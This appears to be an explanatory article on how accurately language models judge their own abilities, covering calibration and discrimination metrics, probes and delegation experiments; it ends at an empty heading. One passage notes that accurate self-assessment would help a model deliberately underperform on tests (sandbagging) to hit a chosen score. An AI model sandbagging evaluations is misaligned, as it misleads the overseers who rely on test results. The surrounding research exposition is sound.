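# Can an AI model's judgement of its own abilities stay accurate when evaluations supply the evidence?

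## What it means for a model to assess its own abilities

A language model's self-assessment is what the model states, or shows by its choices, about which tasks it can do and how reliably. Developers and outside testers measure these abilities by running the model on tasks and scoring the results. The scores often differ from the self-assessment, and researchers study how large the difference is, where the self-assessment comes from, and whether test results can correct it.

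Coding agents are a simple example. An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it open files, run commands and read the output over many steps. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes an engineer who wants an agent to repair an authentication service and first asks for the chance of success. The agent answers 72%, citing a clear error message and a fix that follows patterns already in the code. Midway through the work, another agent running on the same underlying model puts the chance at 78%. A reviewing agent reads the finished patch and gives 92%, calling it "a correct and complete fix". Another reviewer, told to look for bugs, still gives 85%, but the patch fails.

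One failure does not prove that the 72% estimate was wrong, since even if it were right, 28 in every 100 such patches would be expected to fail. The error shows up only over many tasks. On 100 repair jobs, reviewing agents running on GPT-5.2-Codex predicted a 73% success rate on average, but the true rate was 35%.

### Why a model does not know its own test scores

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling program uses the scores to pick the next token, and the cycle repeats until the reply is complete. The model's weights are the numbers that determine how the function behaves. Developers set them by training the model, first to predict the next token in a very large body of text, then in further rounds that favour useful answers. The context window is the limited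 list of tokens the model can take in at one time. It holds the instructions, the conversation so far and any documents or tool output.

A model's weights do not change in ordinary use, so information specific to a conversation has to be in the context window, and it is gone when the conversation ends. In an evaluation, testers typically open a new conversation for each of several hundred tasks, and a separate program marks the answers and computes the total. None of those conversations contains the total, and many do not contain the result of their own task. Since the evaluation also leaves the weights unchanged, the model has no record to consult if someone asks it the next day how it did.

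A model can learn little about its own abilities from published scores, because developers collect most of the training text before the finished model exists. That text may include its predecessors' results but few, if any, of its own. Products with a "memory" feature save notes and paste them back into the context window, but someone still has to supply the results.

### Capability depends on the conditions

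Whether a model can do something depends on the conditions, so a claim about its ability needs to state them. Capability is how often a model succeeds at a kind of task with a given prompt, set of tools, amount of effort and number of attempts. An evaluation result is the score for such attempts, on one task or summed over many.

The book *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives an extreme example in which the same model took the same mathematics test twice. It scored 93.18% when its output was capped at 1,024 tokens, but 0.08% when the cap was eight tokens, because the lower cap cut off almost every response before it reached an answer.

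Smaller gaps are routine, and many come from the harness, the software around a model that contains its instructions, runs its tools and trims long conversations. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks, in a standardized harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The same model scored 27% on the 100 tasks that Kaddour and colleagues drew from that benchmark and ran in their own set-up. If it had put its chances at 50% each time, its estimate would have been 23 points too high in Kaddour's set-up, about 4 too high in the standardized harness and about 5 too low in Claude Code. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) reports that a harness that helps one model can hurt another, so the model could not apply a standard correction even if it knew which harness it was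 in.

Whether a model counts as able to answer a question also depends on how many of its attempts must be right. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) had each model try each question five times. For open-ended mathematics, they counted a question as within the model's ability if any of the five answers was right. For multiple-choice science, where a guess often succeeds, they required three right answers. Two right answers out of five would therefore count as ability in mathematics but not in science.

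Harding and Sharadin's *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* proposes, roughly, that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". It compares the model to a man who can tell Ming vases from forgeries, and who still has that skill even though he makes mistakes in a badly lit room. On this view, prompts and harnesses change a model's performance but not its capabilities. That suits a tester who wants to know what a model might do when used by skilled people. But an agent deciding whether to start on a bug needs to know its success rate with the prompt and harness it actually has.

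On either view, a single success or failure is weak evidence about a model's abilities. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that picks every token at random. It could produce any correct answer by luck, yet it would have almost no abilities. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats one failed item as an observation, not yet a diagnosis, because ambiguous wording or an error in extracting the answer can also cause a failure.

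### Four things a model can assess

The engineer's opening question was about *in-advance confidence*, the probability of success that a model gives before it attempts a task. This can be hard to measure cleanly, because a model that reasons privately could solve the whole task before giving its "advance" estimate. To prevent this, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) had to turn off hidden reasoning for the short programming tasks in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*

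*After-the-fact confidence* is the probability a model gives that its answer is correct, once it has produced that answer. The model can then inspect the answer, and it is judging that answer rather than predicting its own performance. Any competent reviewer could judge whether a finished patch works, for example, but whether the model will manage to write a working patch is a fact about the model.

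A *capability profile* is a set of estimated success rates, one for each domain. In *LADDER*, Yin, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models to estimate their accuracy in each of 20 academic subjects, without showing them any record of their answers, and compared the estimates with measured accuracy. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered about 93% of the questions correctly, but its estimates were too low by 68 percentage points on average.

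General statements such as "I cannot multiply large numbers" are the hardest to check because they leave out the conditions. This statement might be true of a model working alone but false when the model has a calculator. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) advises people to specify the tools, the surrounding system and the sampling settings whenever they describe what a model can do. The same advice applies to a model's descriptions of itself.

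One of these self-assessments can be accurate while another is useless. For example, a model might solve 60 of 100 tasks in a domain after predicting a 60% chance of success on each. Its profile is exact, but its in-advance confidence doesn't help identify the 40 tasks it should not attempt.

A model can also express its self-assessment through a choice instead of a number. Yang and colleagues had models choose between solving a question and handing it to a stronger system, and Barkan and colleagues had models accept or decline paid work.

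### Where a self-assessment comes from

Evaluation results can reach a model by three routes. Someone can put them in the context window, as scores or as a record of past tasks and their verdicts. The model can also encounter successes and failures as it works, such as when a test fails, a command returns an error, or a user rejects its last submission. This evidence is also in the context window, but it arrives piecemeal and the model has to tally it. Or developers can train the model on scored outcomes, as Yang and colleagues did when they turned each set of five attempts into a label and trained the model to predict it. The effects of training last beyond the conversation, but the model uses the same weights to solve tasks and to assess itself, so training it to judge its ability can alter that ability.

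Without any of these, a model has only its training text to go on, meaning what people have written about themselves, the difficulty of tasks and earlier AI systems. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested how much of a model's self-description concerns that model in particular. Their nine evaluations mostly cover conduct, such as whether a model abandons a correct answer under pressure, though one covers ability. When models had only a description of the situation, their predictions about themselves barely correlated with what they did (+0.04, where 1 would be perfect). Seeing the exact test questions raised the correlation to +0.24. But when models were asked the same question about "capable AI agents in general", their answers predicted their own behaviour no worse (+0.28). Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models have learned a shared picture of AI assistants from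 text, and that nothing in their usual training rewards them for tracking their own tendencies.

Models tend to do badly on the same tasks, so general information about models is a useful guide to a particular model's abilities. In Blandfort and Pawar's test of academic subjects, a given model's results correlated at +0.83 with the average score of the other models. A correlation that high would let a model rank its subjects quite well using only information about which ones are hard for models in general.

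A model's estimate of its overall level is a separate problem. Older text describes weaker systems, so a model that judged itself by that text would rate itself too low. DeepSeek-V4-Pro may be an example, although Yin and colleagues do not trace the cause. Apart from its 68-point underestimate, it judged the *differences* between subjects about as accurately as GPT-5.5, whose estimate of its overall level was nearly right.

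### From trivia questions to long tasks

Early research dealt with short factual questions. In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) checked whether the probabilities three models assigned to their answers matched how often the answers were right. They reported "a relatively emphatic no".

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), the reference point for later work, reports more encouraging results from models of up to 52 billion weights at Anthropic. The largest models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, meaning that their probabilities matched how often the answers were correct. Replacing one option with "none of the above" hurt both accuracy and calibration.

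Kadavath and colleagues then introduced two quantities that researchers still use. The first, P(True), measures a model's confidence in an answer it has already given. The experimenter shows the model its answer and asks whether it is true or false, and the score is the probability the model assigns to "true". With no worked examples in the prompt, the scores were poor and mostly near 50%, but with twenty examples they became reasonably calibrated. Showing the model several of its other attempts at the question also helped, mainly when the answers were short.

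P(IK), short for "probability that I know", is a model's confidence, before it answers a question, that it knows the answer. Models had to be trained to predict it. For each trivia question, the team sampled 30 answers. If 20 were correct, the training data included the question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". The resulting predictor was very well calibrated on new trivia questions. On arithmetic, code and story completion, it still separated easier questions from harder ones to some degree, but its probabilities were often far off, usually too low. Its predictions also changed with the contents of the context window. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, a model estimated an 18% chance that it knew the answer. The estimate rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was added to the context.

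A model that predicts which questions it can answer might only have learned which questions are hard in general. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues trained two models on different text and looked at the questions that only one of them answered correctly. Each model gave higher P(IK) to the questions it got right itself, but only by about six percentage points, so the model-specific signal was small.

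These findings come from earlier models that mostly answered in one go and had no tools. "Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" also warned that models with further training for a specific purpose would be less well calibrated. Agents reopened the question. Kaddour and colleagues extend P(IK) to P(IS), the "probability that I succeed". This is a substantial change, because fixing a bug does not depend on recall alone, as naming the capital of France does, but on a long series of edits, commands and tests, in a harness whose quirks may be new to the model.

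### What a wrong self-assessment costs

The most obvious harm from a model misjudging its abilities is wasted attempts. In an experiment by Barkan and colleagues, a model is offered programming jobs, earning a dollar for each success and losing a dollar for each failure. It can do about half the jobs, so taking every one earns nothing on average. A model that knew exactly which jobs it could do would average 50 cents per offer without being any better at programming.

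False assurance harms the user more than the model. If after-the-fact confidence were accurate, a company could accept high-confidence patches automatically and send the rest to human reviewers. But if the model assigns 92% confidence to a broken patch, the company would accept it without review. Underrating is also harmful, because a model that acted on DeepSeek-V4-Pro's estimates would refuse or delegate a lot of work it could have done correctly. Yang and colleagues consider a small local model that refers hard questions to a larger one in the cloud, where overconfidence leads to wrong answers and underconfidence leads to paying for help the small model did not need.

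Better self-assessment also has risks. Barkan and colleagues point out that in a cyberattack a failed step can lead to detection, so an agent that can tell beforehand which steps will fail is more useful to an attacker. Better self-assessment also helps a model that deliberately underperforms on a test, because the model has to know which questions it could have answered to hit a chosen score.

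## How accuracy is measured, and how accurate models are before they see results

To check a model's self-assessment, researchers compare its predictions with its actual success rates. They get the predictions by asking the model, but measuring the success rates takes more work because the model may answer the same question differently when asked again.

### Finding the true success rate

The usual method is to run the same model on the same task several times and count. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, define the success rate on a question as the probability that an answer sampled from the model, under fixed settings, matches the answer key. They estimate it from K sampled answers:

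estimated success rate = number of correct answers ÷ K

The success rate was estimated from 50 answers (K = 50) for small models, but from only five (K = 5) for GPT-OSS-20B, which costs more to run. If the true rate is 50%, an estimate from 50 answers is typically off by about 7 percentage points, and an estimate from five is off by about 22. Five answers can't give a measured rate of exactly 50%, so a model that correctly predicted 50% would still appear to be wrong by at least 10 points.

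Barkan and colleagues scored only one attempt per task, which is weak evidence about any single task. But their first experiment had 1,140 tasks, enough to estimate the overall success rate to within about three percentage points. That is precise enough to show whether a model's predictions are too high on average.

Smaller choices also affect the comparison. *Blind Spots* (2026), which covers tasks in a computer terminal, reports averaging five samples of each prediction, because a model's stated confidence varies between samples, as its answers do. The model sees only the task instruction when it predicts, not the files it will work on. An attempt that ends in an error counts as a failure, even if nothing in the instruction hinted at the error.

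Problems with the answer key can also make a model look overconfident. In a small exploratory test reported in *The Metacognitive Probe*, Oliveira (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash who won the 1998 Nobel Prize in Physics. The model named the right three people and gave its confidence as 100, but the scoring program marked the answer wrong because the model had included a middle initial that was missing from the key.

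### Scoring predictions task by task

Write p for the probability of success that a model gives for a task, and y for the outcome, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The simplest measure compares the averages:

overconfidence = average p − average y

The reviewing agents in the first section predicted a 73% success rate when the true rate was 35%, so they were overconfident by 38 points. This difference can be small even when individual predictions are far off, because predictions that are too high cancel out those that are too low.

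*Expected calibration error* (ECE) prevents most of that cancelling. Researchers sort the predictions into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and compare the average prediction in each bin with the success rate there:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of tasks in the bin) × |average p in the bin − average y in the bin|

The ECE is never smaller than the gap between mean confidence and success rate, and the two are equal when every bin errs in the same direction. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents halfway through long tasks had a mean confidence of 77.05%, a success rate of 30.77% and an ECE of 0.4629. The gap is 0.4628, almost the same as the ECE, so these agents were overconfident at practically every level of confidence.

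A low ECE does not make predictions useful. The model in the earlier example, which gave every task a 60% chance and solved 60 of 100, has an ECE of zero. The *Brier score* also takes account of whether the predictions vary in the right way:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Lower is better. Predicting 50% every time earns 0.25, and a single prediction of 92% on a patch that fails adds 0.85 to the sum being averaged. The score rewards accurate probabilities. Suppose the true chance of success is q. The expected penalty for predicting p is then

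q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term on the right is zero only when p equals q, so a model does best by giving the true chance. The second term is luck, and it is largest when q is near 50%. Brier scores from two sets of tasks are therefore hard to compare, because one set may contain more tasks with a near-certain outcome.

The standard measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher p than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Random predictions score 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions, so halving every probability would leave it unchanged.

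A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Suppose a model gives four tasks probabilities of 90%, 80%, 70% and 60%, and succeeds on the first and third. Its average prediction is 75% and its success rate is 50%, so it is overconfident by 25 points. The success has the higher prediction in three of the four possible pairs of a success and a failure, so the AUROC is 0.75. But the Brier score is 0.275, which is worse than if the model had predicted 50% for every task. Subtracting 25 points from each prediction improves the Brier score to about 0.21 and leaves the AUROC unchanged. Anyone with a record of the model's results can make this kind of correction, but shifting every prediction by the same amount can't fix the order in which a model ranks its tasks.

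A weakness of ECE is that it depends on how the researcher chooses the bins. For the same four predictions, ECE is 0.25 with one bin for all four tasks and 0.45 with a separate bin for each.

### Scoring a capability profile

A capability profile has one estimate per domain, so it needs different measures. Yin and colleagues use three in LADDER. The main one, *Capability Boundary Fidelity*, is 1 minus the average size of the error:

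fidelity = 1 − average over domains of |estimate − true accuracy|

*Signed bias* keeps the direction of the errors:

bias = average over domains of (estimate − true accuracy)

*Centred shape error* removes the overall level before comparing. From each estimate it subtracts the average estimate, from each true accuracy it subtracts the average true accuracy, and then it averages the size of the remaining differences:

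shape error = average over domains of |(estimate − average estimate) − (true accuracy − average true accuracy)|

Take a model whose true accuracies in four domains are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and three profiles it might give:

| | Domain 1 | Domain 2 | Domain 3 | Domain 4 | Fidelity | Bias | Shape error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | | | |
| Profile A | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 |
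| Profile B | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.90 | +0.1 | 0 |
| Profile C | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.80 | −0.2 | 0 |

Profile A gets the overall level exactly right but doesn't show which domains are strong. Profiles B and C get every difference between domains right, but B is 0.1 too high in every domain and C is 0.2 too low. A and C have the same fidelity, even though their errors are of different kinds.

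Suppose the model hands over any domain where it expects to be right less than half the time. With profile A, it would keep all four domains, including the one where it is right only 30% of the time. With profile C, it would correctly hand over the fourth domain but mistakenly hand over the third, where it is right 60% of the time. With profile B, it would make the right decision in every domain.

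Profile A's fidelity of 0.80 sounds respectable for a guess that treats every domain alike, which is why researchers need a constant guess as a baseline. Yin and colleagues use 50% for every domain. In this example that guess has a fidelity of 0.75, and they calculate how much of the remaining gap a profile closes:

adjusted fidelity = (fidelity − constant's fidelity) ÷ (1 − constant's fidelity)

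Profile A closes 20% of the gap and profile B closes 60%. The adjustment matters because a weak model can outscore a stronger one by always guessing 50%. Mistral-7B answers about 42% of LADDER's questions correctly, so a constant 50% guess would score 0.745, slightly above the 0.742 that Claude Opus 4.7 scored with its actual estimates of itself.

A model that scores well at one level, such as individual questions, may not score well at another, such as whole tests. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) compared two small models on seven kinds of multiple-choice test. Qwen3-4B had better calibration and discrimination than Qwen3-1.7B on individual questions, but its confidence was a worse guide than the smaller model's to which tests it did best on.

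### Skill over a dummy predictor

A model that knows only its overall level can easily beat a 50% baseline, as profile A shows. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) set a harder baseline in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*. They look beyond ability and ask models to predict many features of their own behaviour, such as whether an extra sentence in the prompt would change their answer. If the extra sentence changes a model's answer on only 5% of questions, the model can score 95% by always predicting "no change".

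Their remedy is to compare each model with a *dummy predictor*, a rule that uses the model's overall record and ignores the particular question. For questions with a fixed set of answers, the dummy always gives the most common one. For probabilities, it always gives the average. The measure is then

skill = model's score − dummy's score

Zero means that the model's predictions about itself were no better than this rule. A profile like A would earn exactly zero.

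For probability questions, Zeng and colleagues score each prediction as 1 − (prediction − truth)². When the truth comes from a single attempt, as it did in their main comparison, skill is the dummy's Brier score minus the model's. This leaves strong models little room to show skill. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly, the dummy predicts 90% every time and has a Brier score of 0.09, so even a model that predicted every result perfectly would have a skill of only 0.09. A low skill score can therefore mean either that the model predicts its own results poorly or that the dummy's error was already small.

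### Measuring self-assessment through choices

A model may have learned to produce plausible percentages that are unrelated to what it does, so some researchers look at what it chooses when being wrong carries a penalty.

Each of Barkan and colleagues' programming jobs earned a model $1 if it succeeded and lost it $1 if it failed, so a job with success probability p was worth 2p − 1 dollars on average. A model that cared only about average profit should therefore accept any job with p above 50%. The models stated a probability with each decision, so the researchers could compare the two. At any level of accumulated profit, a single cut-off on the stated probability predicted nearly all of a model's decisions. The models were also risk-averse, turning down some jobs that they gave slightly more than a 50% chance of success.

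This suggests that the stated probabilities are connected to the choices. But each model wrote its probability and then its decision in the same short reply, so it may have made the decision match the number it had just written. Wagers also don't separate caution from low confidence, since either can lead a model to decline the same jobs.

Animals cannot state their confidence as a percentage, so psychologists give them trials of varying difficulty, let them skip some, and check whether they skip the ones they would have failed. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapts this method in the Delegate Game. The model first takes a test that shows which questions it can answer. It then sees the questions again and either answers each one or passes it to a teammate, aiming to maximise the team's total score. The prompt includes a record of the teammate's earlier right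 and wrong answers. If the teammate is right 60% of the time, the model should pass the teammate any question it has less than a 60% chance of answering correctly itself.

*Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the game, first compared models' accuracy on the questions they kept with their accuracy on the whole test. Eight of 11 models did better on the questions they kept when the test was difficult multiple-choice science questions, but only two did when it was short factual questions. This comparison penalises a model for delegating too much or too little, even if it picks sensible questions to delegate. Grok-3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated too often, and GPT-4.1 too rarely. The correlation between a model's decision to answer and its success on the original test is less sensitive to how often it delegates. The highest correlation was 0.32, where 1 would mean that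 a model kept exactly the questions it could answer.

Some of that could come from visible cues, since a model could delegate a long question full of symbols just because it looks hard. Ackerman therefore controlled for question length, subject, human difficulty ratings and similar features. The strongest remaining correlation across 17 models and four sets of questions was 0.3. Few models showed a reliable effect on all four sets, though newer models generally did better.

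These figures probably understate what the models could do. Some rarely delegated, even to a teammate with a perfect record, which may be a habit from training. Success on the earlier test is also only a rough measure of confidence, since a model can be confident and wrong. Where the probabilities a model assigned to each answer option were available, Ackerman could measure its uncertainty directly. That uncertainty correlated with the decision to delegate at almost 0.5 for the best model.

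### How well models predict success in advance

The most direct evidence on models' confidence before they attempt a task comes from the first experiment by Barkan and colleagues. They gave Llama, GPT and Claude models 1,140 short Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark. For each task, they told the model to give the likelihood that it would solve the problem in a single attempt, without solving it, and warned that failing after predicting success would be "a very costly mistake". The same model attempted the task in a separate conversation.

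Every model overestimated its success rate, despite the warning. Most had an AUROC above 0.5, so their predictions contained some information about which tasks they would solve. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this. Only the Claude family improved as its models became more capable, with overconfidence falling from each model to the next and AUROC tending to rise. But most Claude models had a lower AUROC than several of the Llama and GPT models.

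The improvement in AUROC is better evidence of self-knowledge than the fall in overconfidence. If a model's predictions stay the same while its success rate rises, its overconfidence shrinks even though its self-knowledge hasn't changed.

Task difficulty has a similar effect. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models gave an average confidence of 88% in their chosen answers. They were overconfident on logical reasoning but underconfident on an easy version of another test, where their confidence was 80.5% and their accuracy was 92.0%. Their confidence changed too little with the difficulty of the questions. The models gave these figures after answering, but the same reasoning applies to predictions made beforehand. A model whose confidence barely changes will look overconfident on a hard test and underconfident on an easy one, so a finding that all models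 are overconfident depends partly on how hard the test was.

In an extreme case from Oliveira's data, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a confidence of 100 on eleven of 12 factual questions and 95 on the other, though the scorer marked only eight answers correct. On a different set of 24 questions, where the model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, its ratings tracked its accuracy moderately well (a rank correlation of 0.55). Both sets are tiny, and they differ in content as well as rating scale, so the cause of the difference is unclear. Still, the results suggest that when a model gives nearly uniform confidence ratings in one format, those ratings may not reflect everything it could report.

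Zeng and colleagues tested 18 models on nine kinds of question about their own behaviour, using problems from mathematics, coding, safety and social bias. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest overall skill, at +0.147, and the ranking did not simply follow general ability. In one coding example, Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 92% chance that its solution would call one of Python's common built-in functions, but only one of its five solutions did. On one social-bias question, the same model chose "not enough information" all five times. When shown that the answer key had a different option, it put its chance of matching the key at 60%, even though it mentioned in its reasoning that it might lean towards "not enough information".

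The average of +0.147 is hard to interpret as a measure of how well models know their own abilities. Two of the nine kinds of question ask for free text, where the dummy predictor scores zero by definition, and these raise the average considerably. The strict limit on skill for easy questions lowers it. Only one of the nine kinds asks how likely the model is to answer correctly, and by default it includes the correct answer, which a model would not have when deciding whether to accept a task. When Zeng and colleagues hid the answer, the average score of six frontier models on this kind of question fell from 0.789 to 0.759.

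A model can also rate itself on a whole kind of task from a description. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) tested this with tables of data, where each task was to predict one column from the others, such as whether a diabetic patient would return to hospital within 30 days. Four models read a description of each of 31 datasets and rated how well they would do as a predicted AUROC, a score from 1 to 5, and a decimal from 0 to 1.

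For the three smaller models, the ratings had no relation to actual performance, while GPT-4o's had some. Ren and colleagues also ran each model on the data and measured how widely its predictions varied from row to row. For all four models, this spread was a much better guide to performance than the ratings, and measuring it required no self-assessment or correct answers. When a model gave nearly the same probability for every row, it usually did badly. The spread accounted for about 60% of the variation in performance between datasets for GPT-4o and 27% for Llama-3.1-8B.

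Their results also raise a problem for capability profiles, because a model that does well on one question about a medical dataset may do poorly on another question about the same data. Differences between datasets accounted for only 19% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's performance, and the rest was between questions about the same dataset. This is partly because some columns are harder for any method to predict. After adjusting for that, the share between datasets rose to 53%, so the model did have stronger and weaker subjects. But a user who knows only the model's average for a subject still knows little about how it will do on the next task.

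GPT-4o and its contemporaries are old models, and better ones may rate themselves better. How the question is asked also matters. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) asked 12 newer models to rate their confidence, the effort a task had taken and their ability to do it, across 38 tasks. Ratings of effort or ability usually separated right answers from wrong ones better than confidence did. The best single rating beat confidence by roughly 7 to 10 points of AUROC on average, depending on the type of model and the difficulty of the tasks. That figure somewhat overstates the advantage, because it compares confidence with whichever rating turned out best for each model. The main results also come from ratings given after the task, although Bhattacharyya and colleagues report that effort and ability ratings helped when models gave them before starting.

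### What activations reveal before the first word

Ren's measure of spread captured information about a model's performance that the model's own ratings lacked. Other researchers have looked for such information inside the model. As a model processes a question, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A *linear probe* is a weighted sum of these numbers. Researchers choose the weights so that the sum is high for questions the model later answered correctly and low for those it got wrong. They then apply the probe to new questions, using the activations from after the model has processed the question but before it generates any tokens.

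Cencerrado, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained probes of this kind on trivia questions, using models from three families with 7 to 70 billion weights. The probes predicted success on other trivia questions and on other sets of factual questions better than the models' own stated predictions did. When a model replied "I don't know", the probe had usually given a low score, so the score seems to be related to how the model behaves as well as to whether it is right. The probes did not work well on mathematical reasoning.

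Lugoloobi and colleagues had more success there by training probes directly on mathematics and code. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the probe predicted success on mathematics problems with an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.64 for a predictor that used only the words of the question and 0.61 for one that used only its length. On code, the words-only predictor often did nearly as well as the probe. It scored 0.86 against the probe's 0.91 for one small coding model, and slightly outperformed the probe for another. In those cases, the probe may be detecting little more than whether a problem looks hard. The researchers did not compare the probes with the models' stated confidence.

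Lugoloobi and colleagues tested this more directly on about 4,000 competition problems that had difficulty ratings based on students' results. Probes recovered the students' difficulty ratings with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, but the correlations for the model's own success rate were only 0.40 to 0.64. This fits the earlier evidence that models represent what is generally hard better than they represent their own abilities. The probe for the model's own performance still predicted GPT-OSS-20B's failures better than the students' difficulty ratings did.

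The probe predicted outcomes less well when the model reasoned for longer. When GPT-OSS-20B moved from low to high reasoning effort, its accuracy on mathematics rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. This is probably because more of the outcome then depends on steps the model has not yet taken. Some of the information may also have changed form, since a more flexible, non-linear probe still reached 0.76. Results from models that answer immediately may therefore not hold for current models, which often reason at length.

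The findings of Cencerrado and colleagues imply that a model contains some information about its future success that its stated confidence does not reflect. The reason is less clear. The model may be unable to use this information when it composes a percentage, or it may be able to use it but never have learned which percentage should go with which internal signal. A probe avoids the second problem because researchers fit it to hundreds or thousands of graded answers from the model whose success it predicts. The model that gives a percentage has usually seen none of those grades. Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK) predictor also learned from graded answers, so it had the same advantage as a probe.

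## What it takes to respond to evaluation results

A developer can show a model the same graded answers used to train a probe, but the model's estimate of its abilities may not change, or may change in a way the grades don't justify.

A self-assessment is *responsive* to evaluation results if different results would have changed it in the right direction and by roughly the amount they warrant. Suppose a coding agent passes 5 of 20 repair jobs and then gives itself a 43% chance of fixing the next bug. To tell whether that estimate is responsive, a tester needs to know what the agent would have said after passing 15 of the 20. If it would still have said 43%, the results did not affect the estimate.

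The definition draws on the theory of knowledge. Robert Nozick proposed in 1981 that a person knows something by a given method only if they would not believe it by that method if it were false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* calls this requirement by its usual name, the sensitivity condition. Someone who glances at a stopped clock at the one moment it is right has a true belief about the time, but would have formed the same belief ten minutes later, when it would be false. More generally, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person whose belief is true by accident would still hold it in some very similar situation where it is false.

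Responsiveness ties a self-assessment to evaluation results rather than directly to the facts, as Nozick's condition does for belief. A perfectly responsive model that receives scores from a faulty answer key will therefore be wrong about itself. Flores, in *Why Think that Belief is Evidence-Responsive?*, argues that nobody counts as believing something without the capacity to update it rationally on relevant evidence. On that view, if no result could change the percentage a model states, that percentage would not express a belief. But a model might have this capacity and still not use it when the scores arrive, so the capacity alone is not enough for someone relying on the model.

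This kind of "what if" is easier to check in a language model than in a person. An experimenter can run the same model on two prompts that differ only in the score, 5 in one and 15 in the other, and the model won't remember the first run during the second. If the results reach the model through training, the experimenter has to train two copies on different results, which takes more compute.

### Four cases that look like responsiveness

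High accuracy doesn't show that a model responds to evaluation results. If a model's training text happened to contain a table of success rates that matched its own, its capability profile would be exactly right, but it would go on giving the old coding figure even if further training made it worse at coding. GLM-5's profile had a fidelity of 0.904 before Yin and colleagues showed it any record of its answers, so their test results could not have shaped that profile. A responsive model can also be inaccurate. If an agent lowers its estimate from 80% to 43% after a bad test but its true success rate is 25%, the new estimate is still 18 points too high.

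Suppose a model reads that it passed 25% of its repair jobs, repeats the figure correctly when asked, and still predicts an 80% chance of passing the next one. It has copied the number from its context window without using it in its prediction. Copying is easy for models, and all 18 that Yin and colleagues tested reproduced their accuracy in each subject exactly when the prompt supplied it. One high prediction might still be reasonable, because the next job could be unusually simple, but the average prediction over many similar jobs should fall.

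Whether a model should adjust its predictions separately for each subject depends on how well its past results in that subject predict its results on new tasks. In a separate analysis, Yin and colleagues used results on the first four questions in each subject to predict results on the next four. Separate success rates for each subject predicted better than a single overall rate in only two of six set-ups. After a short test, a model may therefore be right to lower all its predictions without changing which subjects it considers its strongest and weakest.

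A third model changes its estimate as much after false feedback as after true feedback. This could happen in experiments like the one in *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, where the model is told in the prompt, truthfully or not, that an earlier answer was wrong. Responding equally to both is sometimes correct. Suppose an agent is 80% sure that a patch works, and a tester who rejects 90% of broken patches and 10% of working ones rejects it. The odds that the patch works fall from 4:1 to 4:9, a probability of about 31%. The agent should make this revision even if the rejection is a mistake, because it cannot tell which rejections are mistakes. If the tester instead rejects half of all patches regardless of quality, the rejection gives no evidence about the patch, and the estimate should stay at 80%.

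Revising a self-estimate equally after reliable and unreliable feedback is a fault only when the model has some way to tell them apart, such as a test log, the tester's past record, or the chance to run the patch. A model that ignores these and adopts whatever it was last told is deferring to the speaker. It would pass a check in which the experimenter changes the score and sees whether the model's estimate follows, so that check cannot distinguish responsiveness to evidence from deference.

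The last case is a new version of a model that reads its predecessor's scores and adopts them. Its estimate would change if those scores changed, but not if its own results did. The old scores are still some evidence, because models tend to fail on the same tasks, but it is a mistake to give them as much weight as the new version's own results. A model can make a milder version of this mistake whenever its harness changes, because its earlier scores come from other conditions.

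Responsiveness is also different from acting well on an estimate. In the paid-work experiment by Barkan and colleagues, any job with more than a 50% chance of success was worth taking. An agent that lowered its estimate from 80% to 60% should still have accepted, so its choice would not have shown the revision. Raising the penalty for failure to $2 would move the break-even point to 67%, and the agent should then refuse. If it states 60% and accepts anyway, either it uses its estimate badly or the stated number doesn't guide its choices.

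### How far an estimate should move

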